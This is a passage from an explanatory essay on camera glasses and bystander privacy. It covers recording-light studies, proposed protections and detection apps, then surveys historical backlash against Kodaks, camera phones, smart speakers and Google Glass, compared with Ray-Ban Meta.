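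Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, quotes lawyer Gene Kang as saying that people who see a phone pointed at them and don't object may arguably have given implied consent. That argument is much harder to make for camera glasses, because the person may not know they are being recorded.

Disapproval can limit use even when nobody objects aloud. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* describes an owner who stopped wearing her glasses after reading that contractors had reviewed intimate footage and that men were filming themselves harassing women. She reasoned that she would be uncomfortable near a wearer, so others would be uncomfortable near her. In Bicchieri's terms, she was acting on a normative expectation. Other owners told Engadget they wear the glasses less often because they fear looking "creepy".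 These are anecdotes from a few owners, but they describe changes in actual use that a count of confrontations would miss.

### Do recording lights work?

A recording light is supposed to make up for the missing gesture. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar light, the one beside a laptop's webcam. The 98 participants thought the study was about how people perform computer tasks. While they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, the webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. It did so again while they filled in a paper test in front of the laptop.

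Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. About 28% mentioned the light or the webcam coming on during the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When participants chose from a list of possible events instead, the figures rose to 45% and 5%. The webcam footage supports the higher figures, since 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test.

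Some people noticed the light without appearing to understand it. Of the 44 who said a light had come on during the computer task, 20 didn't also say that the webcam had started recording. Portnoff and colleagues caution that some of the 20 may not have realised they could choose more than one answer.

They then tested a much stronger signal on a new group: a blinking red camera symbol that filled the screen. 93% noticed it during the computer task and 59% during the paper test. But only 25% reported that the webcam was recording during the computer task, compared with 38% of those who saw just the ordinary light. The difference was not statistically significant, so the symbol may not have reduced understanding, but it didn't improve it. Several people remembered red arrows or shapes.

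A laptop is an imperfect stand-in for camera glasses. Its user sits at arm's length from the webcam's indicator light, which should make it easier to see than a light on glasses across a pub. But people talking to a wearer look at the wearer's face, so they may be more likely to notice a light there than laptop users, few of whom look at their webcam.

Later research on wearable cameras supports this. *Beyond LED status lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) studied what a privacy notice on a body-worn camera needs to do. According to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025), it found that status lights are often too subtle and that participants strongly preferred a physical shutter, because they could see that it covered the lens. With a status light, bystanders have to trust that the camera is off when the light is off.

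*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with people who wear camera glasses. According to Wang and colleagues, many of these wearers thought about bystanders but found it hard in practice to do anything for them. Wang and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that the glasses' indicator light is hard to see in bright surroundings and means nothing to people who don't know the glasses. Bukhari and colleagues cite it as evidence that sleek frames often hide the camera. Because these were interviews with wearers, they can suggest why bystanders miss a recording but can't show how often they do.

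In the Chinese survey, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered the light sufficient. When Wang and colleagues asked which other kinds of notice people wanted, even fewer said none (6% of bystanders and 19% of wearers). Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders, at 72%. Wearers slightly preferred telling people themselves, at 60%, but only 35% of bystanders chose that option, perhaps because they doubted that wearers would do it.

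A light also fails if the bystander is looking at something else. Bukhari and colleagues asked eight researchers to design signals for people who are distracted, facing away or wearing headphones. Their ideas included a large outward-facing screen with a recording message, alerts on nearby phones, and a light and tone that grow stronger when the camera detects a bystander. Seven students rated the ideas in imagined situations, such as sitting an exam or filling in a form at a bank. They gave purely visual signals low marks when the bystander was busy, and preferred combinations of light, sound and vibration in private situations. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 participants, and nobody used a working device, so the ratings are weak evidence of how many people would notice.

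Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) took a prototype body-worn camera out of the laboratory. It had a screen that showed the camera's image, so bystanders could see whether they were in the frame. The researchers noted that nobody had previously evaluated such screens in real-world settings.

Some people also tamper with the recording light. Meta acknowledges, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Perhaps Meta Should Not Have Spent Decades Being Creepy*, that they have used sophisticated methods to modify or destroy it, and the company now disables the camera when the glasses detect this. Bystanders still have less reason to trust an unlit light than a lit one, because the people with the most reason to hide their recording are also the most likely to tamper with the light.

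### Twelve ways to protect bystanders

In a second study, Wang and colleagues paired ten researchers and designers with ten people who used camera glasses. Each participant used descriptions, pictures and mock-ups to rate twelve technologies from 1 to 7 for privacy protection, convenience, transparency and social acceptability.

| Technology | How it works | What the raters thought |
|---|---|---|
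| Ring of coloured lights | Colour shows whether the glasses are filming, streaming or using AI | Users gave its protection 5.7, researchers 3.9 |
| Audio alert | The glasses make a shutter sound or announce a video | Mediocre ratings; awkward in company |
| Outward-facing display | A screen on the glasses shows their recording status | Mediocre ratings; ugly |
| Broadcast to nearby phones | The glasses send their status to phones around them | 5.05 for protection, 3.45 for acceptability |
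| Hand gestures | An open palm means stop | Weak protection; no user chose it for public places |
| Wearable markers | Bystanders wear a code or beacon that means "do not record" | Weak protection; puts the burden on the victim |
| Preference broadcasting | A bystander's phone sends out a standing refusal or consent | Drains batteries; leaves out people without smartphones |
| Permission requests | The glasses ask each bystander's phone before recording | About 5.7 for protection, but 2.6 from users for convenience |
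| Automatic face blurring | Software hides unauthorised faces | About 5.5 for protection; heavy on batteries |
| Geofencing | The camera switches off in sensitive places | Highest protection: 6.8 from researchers, 6.0 from users |
| Digital watermark | Each recording carries a device identity and time | Moderate ratings; needs real-name registration |
| Face matching | A platform alerts registered people who appear in an upload | Moderate ratings; needs a database of faces |

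Wang and colleagues trace the problems to four trade-offs. The first is between visibility and disruption, because a signal that everyone notices also interrupts what they are doing. One user imagined a loud voice coming from the glasses as they took a photo and found the idea mortifying.

Giving bystanders control over recording also requires effort from them, because those who wanted to stay out of a recording would have to learn a gesture, wear a marker or answer a request. Several raters thought this shifted responsibility from the person with the camera to the person being recorded. A user pointed out that anyone who had to ask 100 people at a tourist site for permission would miss the picture.

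Automatic protection avoids that burden but takes decisions away from the wearer. Blurring can hide the wrong person, and satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building. Some raters described glasses with compulsory limits as deliberately crippled. Bystanders might not feel better, since they couldn't see that the software had blurred them.

The last trade-off is between accountability and exposure. A watermark helps trace an abusive recording only if someone knows who owns the device, and face matching requires people who care about privacy to provide their face data.

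The raters' choices depended heavily on the place. For gyms and changing rooms, 60–70% chose geofencing. For public places, 80% chose the ring of lights because nothing more elaborate seemed practical in a crowd, though the researchers among them doubted that it protected anyone. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 raters, and discussing the options in pairs may have pushed them towards agreement.

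One user had a simpler proposal: "Just tell the glasses wearer 'don't record me,' isn't that better?" This is free and needs no technical standard, but it works only if the bystander knows about the camera and is willing to speak up.

### Apps that detect nearby glasses

Apps can now help bystanders notice camera glasses. Nearby Glasses, a free app by Yves Jeanrenaud, warns its user when it detects them nearby. It had passed 100,000 downloads by August 2026, according to Hong. WorldPing's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* mentions another free app, Zuckoff.

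Unlike the broadcasting system in the table, these apps don't need manufacturers' cooperation. Nearby Glasses looks for company identifiers in the radio signals that devices already send out. Early versions recognised the identifiers of Meta, Essilor and Snap, so they would miss glasses from other makers. Other products that used the same identifiers could cause false alarms. Hong gives no detection or error rates. Jeanrenaud calls the method imperfect and expects it to remain so.

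A larger problem is that the apps detect glasses, not recording, as TechFeed explains. If someone wears the glasses for ten hours and films for ten minutes, an alert at a random moment would coincide with filming one time in 60. Bystanders can't tell which alerts those are, so they can only object to the glasses themselves. That encourages stigma more than a norm about recording, because a blind person using the glasses to read a menu would set off the same alert as a voyeur.

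Also, few people have the apps so far. About 100,000 people have downloaded Nearby Glasses, which is equal to only 1% of the population of a city of ten million.

### How many encounters could end in an objection?

For a recording light to lead to an objection, a bystander has to notice it, understand what it means and speak up. Multiplying the rates for these three steps gives a rough estimate of the share of encounters that lead to an objection, where an encounter is one bystander and one wearer who is recording.

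Portnoff and colleagues found that about 5% of participants noticed a webcam's indicator light while busy with something else, and 45% noticed it while facing it during a computer task. About 55% of the latter group also reported being recorded. In the Chinese survey, 26–51% of bystanders said they would ask the wearer to stop.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Ask the wearer to stop | Objections per 100 encounters |
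|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby but busy with something else | 5% | 55% | 26–51% | 0.7–1.4 |
| Facing the light | 45% | 55% | 26–51% | 6–13 |

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that everyone who says they would object does so. If only one in ten did, there would be about one objection per 1,000 encounters with busy strangers and about one per 100 face-to-face encounters. The field studies reported no confrontations, which fits the lower figures better, but they were too small to rule out the higher ones.

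Bystanders may notice recording more often than these studies suggest. The webcam recorded for only ten seconds, and a longer recording gives people more time to notice. A bystander may also recognise the glasses without seeing the light. None of these studies measured how often that happens with current models, and the rate will change as more people learn what the glasses look like.

Plausibly, then, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 passing strangers would object, and between one in 100 and one in ten people who are face to face with the wearer. In the invented example of the man with 40 encounters a day, wearing the glasses stopped being worthwhile once 1.5% of the people he met objected. Passing strangers would probably object less often than that, but the people at his table might reach that rate if they were willing to risk an argument with someone they know.

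## What happened to earlier devices that people resented?

People have complained about small cameras since the Kodak went on sale in 1888. The Kodak, the camera phone, the smart speaker and the doorbell camera all spread anyway, and the broadest bans on the devices didn't last. Some rules about particular uses have lasted much longer, including a 1903 New York law that is still in force.

### The Kodak fiend

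Before George Eastman's first Kodak in 1888, photography usually required training and bulky equipment. The Kodak came loaded with roll film. Its owner pressed a button, then mailed the camera to the factory, where Eastman's staff developed the pictures and put in a new roll. History News Network puts sales at more than 100,000 by 1896, and Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* gives 1.2 million by 1905, about a twelvefold increase in nine years. The Smithsonian article's claim that the company had persuaded nearly a third of Americans to take up photography looks too high, because it would mean more than 20 photographers for every Kodak sold.

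People minded that a Kodak could catch them mid-yawn, without the chance to prepare that they had in a portrait studio. *The Kodak Fiend*, a December 1890 item in the Hawaiian Gazette, warned readers that somebody had probably photographed them chatting at the post office and passed the picture around for laughs. It advised them to stand up straight and look kindly, because the fiend might be anywhere.

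Women had more to fear from cameras. Advertisements likened photography to hunting. History News Network quotes an 1889 *New York Times* warning that a young man rejected by a woman might photograph her off guard "just out of spite".

The sanctions were mostly informal and sometimes violent. The *Times* reported that Reginald Vanderbilt, of the railroad family, had horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him. Newspapers called the cameras "deadly weapons" but, according to Smithsonian magazine, also paid twice as much for candid pictures of famous people as for studio portraits. Photographers who put up with the disapproval could therefore make money from candid pictures.

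Popular histories also tell of bans. Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) repeats two stories from an American public television history: a resort that forbade Kodaks on its beach, and a temporary ban at the Washington Monument.

Good contemporary evidence supports the beach story. *Hand Camera Snap Shots*, published in the American Journal of Photography in September 1891, reprints a dispatch from Asbury Park, a seaside resort in New Jersey. The town's founder, a Mr. Bradley, had forbidden Kodaks on the beach and ordered the police to arrest anyone taking snapshots. According to the dispatch, women were delighted, because many had given up sea bathing for fear of ending up in a stranger's album. The writer suspected that Bradley was also trying to placate women who were furious with him for making them wear stockings in the water. The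 dispatch is facetious ("the police will do the rest") and mentions no arrests, so although it is good evidence that Bradley banned Kodaks, it is weak evidence that the police enforced the ban. A clipping from about 1894, which the museum in Eastman's former home catalogues as *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach*, suggests that such bans were still in the news.

The evidence for the Washington Monument story is weaker. The same museum holds an 1891 clipping, *Newspaper article regarding S. A. Grant, Acting Secretary of War*, about Grant giving visitors permission to use Kodaks there. Visitors wouldn't usually need permission unless cameras had been restricted, so an earlier ban is plausible. But if there was one, it lasted three years at most. The museum lists the clipping as an Eastman Company advertisement inscribed "Kodak Courtesies", so the company seems to have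 used the episode as publicity.

The stereotype of the camera fiend outlasted these bans. *Rethinking Propriety in the Age of Instantaneous Photography* (2020), a study of E. W. Hornung's 1911 novel *The Camera Fiend*, draws on British newspaper items about camera fiends dated from 1889 to 1911. By 1911 the fiend may have been as much a stock joke as a real fear, but the complaint had persisted even as cameras became common.

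### A right to privacy, and a flour poster

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis proposed a legal answer. Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's letters and diaries, usually on the grounds that they were protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis thought this couldn't be the real reason. Suppose a man writes in his diary that he didn't dine with his wife. The courts would stop a stranger from publishing that fact, although it has no market value and took no skill to write down. Warren and Brandeis argued that the law was really protecting the man's peace of mind, as part of a general right "to be let alone", and that this right should cover his face as well as his diary.

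Warren and Brandeis then explained why the new cameras made a right to privacy urgent. In an English case of 1888, a court had stopped a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait because this broke an unspoken term of their agreement. During the argument, the judge asked about a picture taken "on the sly", and the customer's own lawyer admitted that there would then be no contract to rely on. Contract law protected people well enough while a portrait required a sitting. Once strangers could take pictures secretly, the victim needed a right that held against everybody. That right had to come from tort law, which lets people sue for a wrong without having had any agreement with the wrongdoer.

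The right to privacy that Warren and Brandeis proposed was narrower than many people assume. It would not have covered matters of public interest, and probably not spoken gossip either. They accepted that the law could reach only flagrant cases. They were also much angrier with newspapers than with amateur photographers, and mainly wanted to stop publication. Their proposal would have done little to restrict someone who took snapshots on the beach and kept them private.

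New York's highest court considered the idea twelve years later in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (Parker, 1902). Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, complained that a milling company had circulated about 25,000 flour advertisements bearing her likeness without her knowledge or consent. She said that neighbours had jeered at her and that she had needed medical care. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the company.

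Roberson lost by four votes to three. *The Roberson Privacy Controversy* (Kornstein, 2006) lists the majority's reasons, which included the lack of precedent, the purely mental injury, the many lawsuits that might follow, and the risk to a free press. Chief Judge Alton Parker added that other women would have taken the poster as a compliment. He suggested that the legislature could create a right to privacy if the public wanted one.

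The public was furious. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law* quotes a *New York Times* editorial that called the practice "savage and horrible". One of the judges in the majority defended the decision in a law journal, which was very unusual. At its next session, in 1903, the legislature made it a misdemeanor to use a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let victims sue for damages. The law is still in force, and its current text, the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*, also covers voices.

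When Parker ran for president in 1904, he complained that he couldn't put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson wrote to remind him that "you have no such right as that which you assert", and the *Times* put her letter on its front page. She was right, even under the new statute, which would have protected her from the flour company but didn't stop photographers from taking a candidate's picture in the street.

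The flour company's picture in the Roberson case came from a studio portrait, the kind people had sat for since long before 1888, although histories often present the case as the climax of the Kodak scare. People had been angry about both strangers taking pictures and companies exploiting them, but only the second complaint led to a statute in New York. A plausible reason is that advertisers were easier to regulate. Their posters carried the company's name and hung where the victim could find them, and few voters made a living from other people's portraits. Snapshotters were hard to identify, and by 1905 there were more than a million Kodaks around.

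### Camera phones

Boing Boing made its comparison in 2004, when people were raising almost the same objections to camera phones as they had to the Kodak. Sharp's J-SH04, which went on sale in Japan in late 2000, had made camera phones a mass product. People objected to men who took pictures up skirts and in changing rooms, and employers worried about trade secrets. A camera phone was easier to hide than a Kodak because its owner had an innocent reason to be holding it. The owner could also send the picture to someone else within a minute.

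Gyms told members to keep their phones out of the locker room. In 2003 Samsung restricted camera phones in its own plants, even though it made them. Saudi Arabia went furthest and banned the import and sale of camera phones, but smuggled ones were easy to find, and the government lifted the ban at the end of 2004. A ban on a whole class of device is hard to sustain when ordinary shoppers want the device and banned models look much like permitted ones.

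Japan and South Korea tried to change the device instead. Japanese phone companies gave their camera phones a shutter sound that owners couldn't turn off, although no law required it. A South Korean industry standard of 2004 set the volume at 60 to 68 decibels, about as loud as conversation, even with the phone on silent. Like a recording light, the sound is a design feature that supports a social norm, but it also alerts people who are looking the other way.

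The shutter sound is also easy to avoid by installing a silent camera app, buying a phone abroad or using a hidden camera. South Korean police recorded about 2,400 cases of illegal filming in 2012 and about 6,500 in 2017, and in 2018 tens of thousands of women marched in Seoul against it. These figures show that the sound wasn't enough to stop illegal filming. They don't show that it had no effect, because they include hidden cameras and some of the rise may reflect victims' greater willingness to report. The sound also annoys people who photograph sleeping babies or documents in a library, and in 2023 South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission recommended letting owners switch it off.

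In the United States, the Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to photograph a person's "private area" without consent where that person could reasonably expect privacy. The Act specifies that this can include public places. It applies only in places under direct federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and national parks, so most victims depend on state laws. Like New York's statute, it does not restrict ordinary camera use. Under the Act, a person may still photograph a crowd outside a national monument or take an unwanted picture of a stranger's face.

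### Smart speakers and doorbell cameras

Amazon's Echo, a speaker that listens for its name and answers questions, appeared in 2014, and video doorbells spread around the same time. Both sit on private property, so people who object to them can do little about them. A dinner guest can hardly ban a speaker from someone else's kitchen, and a courier who dislikes a doorbell camera still has to deliver the parcel.

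Smart speaker ownership rose quickly and then levelled off. Edison Research, which surveys Americans aged 12 and over every year, found that 7% owned one in 2017 and about a third did in each year from 2021 to 2024. The plateau might reflect privacy worries, or it might just mean that everyone who wanted a smart speaker had already bought one.

Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera brand, sold well despite a scandal. In December 2019, newspapers reported that hackers had broken into Ring cameras inside people's homes, in one case to talk to a child in her bedroom. Recode reported that Ring's sales that month were nearly three times those of the previous December. Organised protest had more effect on Ring's partnerships with police than on the doorbells themselves.

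*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) examines why some people mind smart speakers and others don't. Seventeen owners kept diaries and gave interviews, and the researchers also interviewed 17 people who had chosen not to own one. Some of the non-owners distrusted the companies, but others saw no use for the device, so you can't tell from sales figures alone whether people who don't buy one object to it or just aren't interested.

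The owners had few privacy concerns, but their explanations showed that many understood the risks only partly or were relying on trust in the company. They seldom used the privacy controls, such as the button that mutes the microphone. With only 34 people, the study was too small to show how common any of this is, but it suggests that owners can be calm about a device without knowing much about it.

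Visitors to these homes had no say in the purchase and often didn't know a speaker was there. In 2019 Rick Osterloh, then head of Google's hardware business, told the BBC that he informed guests about the smart speakers in his home. That would be a sensible norm, but it doesn't seem to have caught on.

Another possible reason for the calm is that people have given up. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. These people still dislike surveillance but go along with it because resistance seems pointless. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example with privacy policies that are too vague or full of jargon to act on.

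In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) asked 1,506 American adults whether they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and whether they had come to accept having little. They classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. The questions were about marketing, so the figure doesn't apply directly to smart speakers, but it is a reason not to assume that people who use a device approve of it.

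### What people said about the Looki L1

Lau and colleagues interviewed people who had already decided whether to buy. Ma and colleagues studied people's first reactions to a device, the Looki L1 clip-on camera. They collected 5,053 public comments, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese, from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu between August and December 2025, leaving out the company's own posts. Software grouped the comments by topic. A researcher then read samples from each group and identified themes, which two colleagues reviewed.

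Many commenters cited fiction. One wrote that "1984 wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap". Others asked whether filming people in public without their consent was legal. Commenters in both languages also expressed resignation, in remarks such as "we gave up privacy years ago". Many who wrote in Chinese described AI surveillance as unstoppable or as the trend of the times.

The two groups also imagined different victims and beneficiaries. English-language commenters talked about partners and friends, and some welcomed the camera because it would stop people from lying about past conversations ("anti-gaslighting tech"). Chinese-language commenters more often pictured a boss or the state behind the camera, and called it "a gift to capitalists". Many commenters in both languages just thought it cost too much.

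Ma and colleagues don't report how many comments fell under each theme, so we can't tell whether more commenters were resigned than objected. People who comment on influencers' videos also aren't a representative sample of the public, and few of them are likely to have met anyone wearing the device.

These people were resigned to the Looki L1 within months of its launch, before they could have got used to it. Their resignation seems to have come from earlier experience with phones, speakers and social media. If so, each device that people grudgingly accept makes the next one a little easier to sell. Talk of inevitability can also weaken a norm by itself, because someone who believes that everybody will soon wear a camera has less reason to object to the first one.

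### A panic that passes?

The best-known argument for ignoring such complaints comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favors faster adoption of new technology. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, describes a pattern in which privacy advocates exaggerate the risks of a new technology, the press and politicians amplify them, and the public eventually finds the product useful and forgets the controversy. Castro (2015), in *The Sky is Not Falling*, names four phases: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. The New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Panic in privacy city* adds that, in Castro and McQuinn's account, smaller "micro panics" interrupt the decline in fear without reversing it.

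ITIF argues that frightened consumers put off buying things that would help them, and that frightened legislators pass bad rules or delay good projects, such as smart electricity meters. In a later article, *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), it tells policymakers not to treat worried survey answers as a demand for regulation, because acceptance "simply takes time".

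ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) counts the 1888 Kodak as an early example of privacy panic, and in some ways it fits. The Washington Monument began admitting Kodaks within three years, and today it would seem absurd for a beach to have people arrested for taking snapshots. Camera phones are an even better example. In 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, used her phone to film a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and her video became important evidence at the officer's trial. A country that had kept camera phones out, as Saudi Arabia tried to, would have prevented voyeurs' pictures but also lost that kind of evidence.

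The thesis's claim that the feared harms "routinely fail to materialize" is harder to support. In the early 2000s, people feared that men would use small cameras to film women secretly, and in South Korea this happened so widely that huge crowds protested in the streets. Where a harm did not materialize, the panic may have helped to prevent it. After 1903, New York companies had good reason to stop printing strangers' faces on flour posters because doing so had become a crime. Someone who looked only at the years after that might conclude that the *Times*'s concern had been unfounded.

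ITIF also illustrates the cycle with well-known technologies, most of which survived. Devices that people rejected for good are less likely to come to mind. Google Glass, which ITIF mentions, had left the consumer market by 2015, and seven in ten consumers said in a survey that privacy concerns would keep them from using it. ITIF treats this as harm done by panic, but it could equally be that people understood the product and didn't want it.

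Part of the difficulty is measuring when a panic ends. One of Castro's slides shows the number of press articles about RFID privacy in two-year periods from 2000 to 2015. RFID tags are the radio tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods. The number of articles would fall if the public had learned that the tags were harmless, but also if new rules had dealt with the worst uses, or if editors had got bored and readers had given up. Anyone who counted articles or sales would think the 58% in the 2015 survey were "moving on".

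The other interpretation is that the device stays in use and people settle for rules about what its owners may do with it. Grouping the restraints by what they targeted gives this interpretation considerable support.

| Restraint | Target | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Asbury Park beach ban, 1891 | The device | Disappeared, date unknown |
| Washington Monument restriction | The device | Over by 1891 |
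| New York privacy statute, 1903 | Use in advertising or trade | Still in force |
| Saudi camera-phone ban | The device | Ended in 2004 |
| Locker-room phone rules, early 2000s | The device, in one kind of room | Still common |
| Shutter sounds in Japan and South Korea | The design | Still usual, but easy to evade |
| Video Voyeurism Prevention Act, 2004 | Intimate pictures without consent | Still in force |

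The locker-room rules are the exception, because they ban the phone itself and have still lasted. Someone controls entry, the room is small, and hardly anyone needs a phone there. By contrast, Asbury Park had a long public beach and visitors who wanted holiday pictures.

This reading can make the outcome sound better than it was. The lasting rules cover only a small part of what people originally complained about. The man whom the Kodak fiend photographed at the post office never got a remedy, and most people now regard being in the background of strangers' photographs as a normal part of going out. Smart speakers have led to hardly any rules that a guest could rely on. Three sets of devices are also too few to establish a general pattern, and all of them stayed in use despite the resentment.

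Both statutes in the table also depend on an identifiable act, either publishing an advertisement or photographing a particular part of somebody's body. A Looki L1 that records a colleague at lunch and saves a summary of the conversation does neither. New York's 1903 law doesn't apply unless the wearer uses the clip for advertising or trade, no matter how long the wearer keeps the summary or how often they search it.

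## Why did Google Glass fail while Meta's glasses sold in the millions?

Stigma hurt Google Glass, a small computer worn like a pair of spectacles, but it was also an expensive prototype with few uses and probably would have failed anyway. People who hope that disapproval can stop a device often cite Glass, though the Kodak, the camera phone and the smart speaker all survived the complaints about them. Ten years after Glass, Meta was selling millions of camera glasses that film better and are harder to spot.

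### The short public life of Google Glass

Google unveiled Glass in 2012. It had a transparent screen above the right eye, a camera next to the screen and a touchpad along the side. In February 2013 Google invited Americans to say on social media what they would do with it, and picked about 8,000 of them to be "Explorers". They each had to pay $1,500 and collect the device in New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles. The first sets reached developers that April, and anyone in the United States could buy one from May 2014.

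The word "glasshole" was in use before most people had seen Google Glass. In March 2013 the 5 Point Café, a Seattle bar, announced that it would refuse wearers, although hardly anyone had a Glass to wear. Its owner, Dave Meinert, admitted that this was partly a joke to get a reaction. In November a second Seattle restaurant told a diner to take his Glass off or leave. The Next Web's *Meta's Ray-Bans are getting banned from UK pubs* mentions Seattle restaurants turning Glass away in 2013, but Meinert was an owner of both, so the two incidents are weaker evidence of a general backlash than they seem.

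In February 2014 a woman wearing Glass in a San Francisco bar argued with customers who objected to being filmed, and she said one of them snatched the device off her face. Many people in the city were already angry about rising rents and the private buses that took technology workers to their offices. They associated anyone wearing a $1,500 Google device with the technology industry, whether or not it was recording.

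Cinemas banned Glass to stop piracy, so their bans don't show that audiences minded being filmed. In January 2014 federal agents questioned a man in Columbus, Ohio, who had worn Glass to a film. He had switched it off and was wearing it because it held his prescription lenses. The Alamo Drafthouse chain banned Glass from its screenings that June, and British cinemas introduced similar bans.

Google responded by telling Explorers in an etiquette guide not to be "creepy or rude". On 15 January 2015 it announced the end of the Explorer programme, and it stopped selling Glass to consumers four days later. But Google released an Enterprise Edition for factories, warehouses and hospitals in 2017 and sold a later version until March 2023.

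### Did stigma kill it?

Glass had so many problems at once that we can't tell from its failure alone which mattered most. To separate their effects, we would need cases with all but one of those problems.

| Explanation | What would support it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Owners use Glass at home but not in public | Confrontations, refusals and worried survey answers, but no published figures on use |
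| Price | Sales jump after a price cut | Google never made a large one |
| Battery | Owners give up because it runs out | Complaints that filming drained it quickly |
| Odd looks | The same electronics sell better in ordinary frames | Google added designer frames in 2014, but the screen still stuck out |
| No compelling use | Owners lose interest even in private, and developers leave | Many developers left |

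In November 2014 Reuters contacted 16 makers of Glass apps. Nine had stopped work or abandoned their projects, mostly because of a lack of customers or the limits of the device, and three more had switched to business software. Stigma could have caused the lack of customers but not the limits of the device.

Workplaces come closest to a natural experiment, because the employer pays for the device, colleagues know what it is for, and there are few strangers to offend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2017 that Glass had cut production time by 25% at the farm machinery maker AGCO. Alphabet was promoting its own product, but the result suggests that the hardware was good enough for a specific job. Glass lasted eight years longer in workplaces than on the consumer market, as we would expect if stigma and price were holding consumers back. But it never became common at work either,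 so removing those two obstacles wasn't enough to make it a mass product.

Opinion polls from the time are less helpful than they look. In Toluna's 2014 survey of 1,000 Americans, about seven in ten gave privacy as a reason not to use Glass, but the reported worries included hackers getting at private data. People who fear hackers are worried about their own privacy and may not care what those around them think. The Pew Research Center polled 1,001 American adults in February 2014, and 53% said it would be a change for the worse if most people wore devices that constantly showed them information about their surroundings, while 37% said it would be for the better. But Pew's question also covered implants and didn't mention cameras.

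The people who made Glass have mostly blamed themselves. Astro Teller, who ran the laboratory that developed it, said in 2015 that Google had allowed and sometimes encouraged too much attention for what was still a prototype. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2025 that he hadn't known enough about electronics supply chains to get the price down. Engineers may prefer to blame problems they could have fixed, but the price was certainly a problem. At $1,500, Glass cost more than most phones and still needed a phone for much of what it did.

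Glass's odd appearance is hard to separate from its stigma, because people could only object to the device if they recognised it. The same device in ordinary frames would have drawn far less ridicule.

Stigma therefore probably made Glass fail sooner and more publicly. Stigma may have had a larger effect on the companies that came next, which had all seen people mock Glass and seen it fail.

### Two quieter failures

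In November 2016, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released Spectacles, sunglasses that recorded ten-second clips. Snap sold them for $130 from bright yellow vending machines. A ring of lights around the camera lit up during recording. They were easy to tell apart from ordinary glasses, but they looked like a toy and attracted much less anger than Glass had. Snap sold more than 150,000 pairs in the first year, far fewer than it had prepared for, and wrote off about $40 million in unsold stock and cancelled orders.

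In September 2021, Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, released smart glasses that looked much like normal Ray-Bans. Ray-Ban Stories, made with EssilorLuxottica, cost $299. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, customers had bought about 300,000 pairs by February 2023, but only 27,000, or 9%, were in use each month. According to company documents, the reasons were poor connections, battery life, and trouble with audio and voice commands.

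Most of the other 91% had presumably gone unused. Both products were cheap and neither faced a backlash on the scale of Glass's, so avoiding stigma isn't enough to make camera glasses succeed.

### What changed with Ray-Ban Meta

The second generation went on sale in October 2023 as Ray-Ban Meta, again at $299. UploadVR's *Meta smart glasses drive EssilorLuxottica's growth* reports that 2 million pairs had sold by February 2025. That is about 125,000 pairs a month, compared with roughly 18,000 for Ray-Ban Stories.

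| | Google Glass | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Screen and camera in plain view beside one eye; no separate recording light | Camera in the corner of an ordinary-looking frame; white recording light |
| Price | $1,500 | $299 at launch; $379 for the 2025 model |
| Brand | Google | Ray-Ban, with Meta second |
| Usefulness | Messages, directions, search, photos and video | Sunglasses or prescription glasses that also play audio, make calls, film, translate and answer questions |
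| Distribution | Invitation at first, then mostly online | Opticians, sunglasses shops and Meta's website |

Ray-Ban Meta does better than Glass in every row, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Comparing it with Ray-Ban Stories is more informative, because the brand, launch price, basic look and shops were much the same. Meta had improved the camera and sound and added livestreaming, and in 2024 it gave American and Canadian owners an AI assistant that could answer questions about what was in the camera's view. Sales per month rose sevenfold. Some of this may have come from heavier marketing, or from a public that had forgotten Glass, but the glasses' greater usefulness looks like the best explanation.

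*Visibility.* Looking like ordinary glasses still mattered, because it let people try Meta's glasses without making it obvious. Luke Fortney of the *New York Times*, quoted in The Week's *Smart glasses*, says the newer models are harder to spot. Many people sitting next to someone wearing Ray-Ban Metas don't know it, whereas Glass wearers had to face the reactions of everyone in the room.

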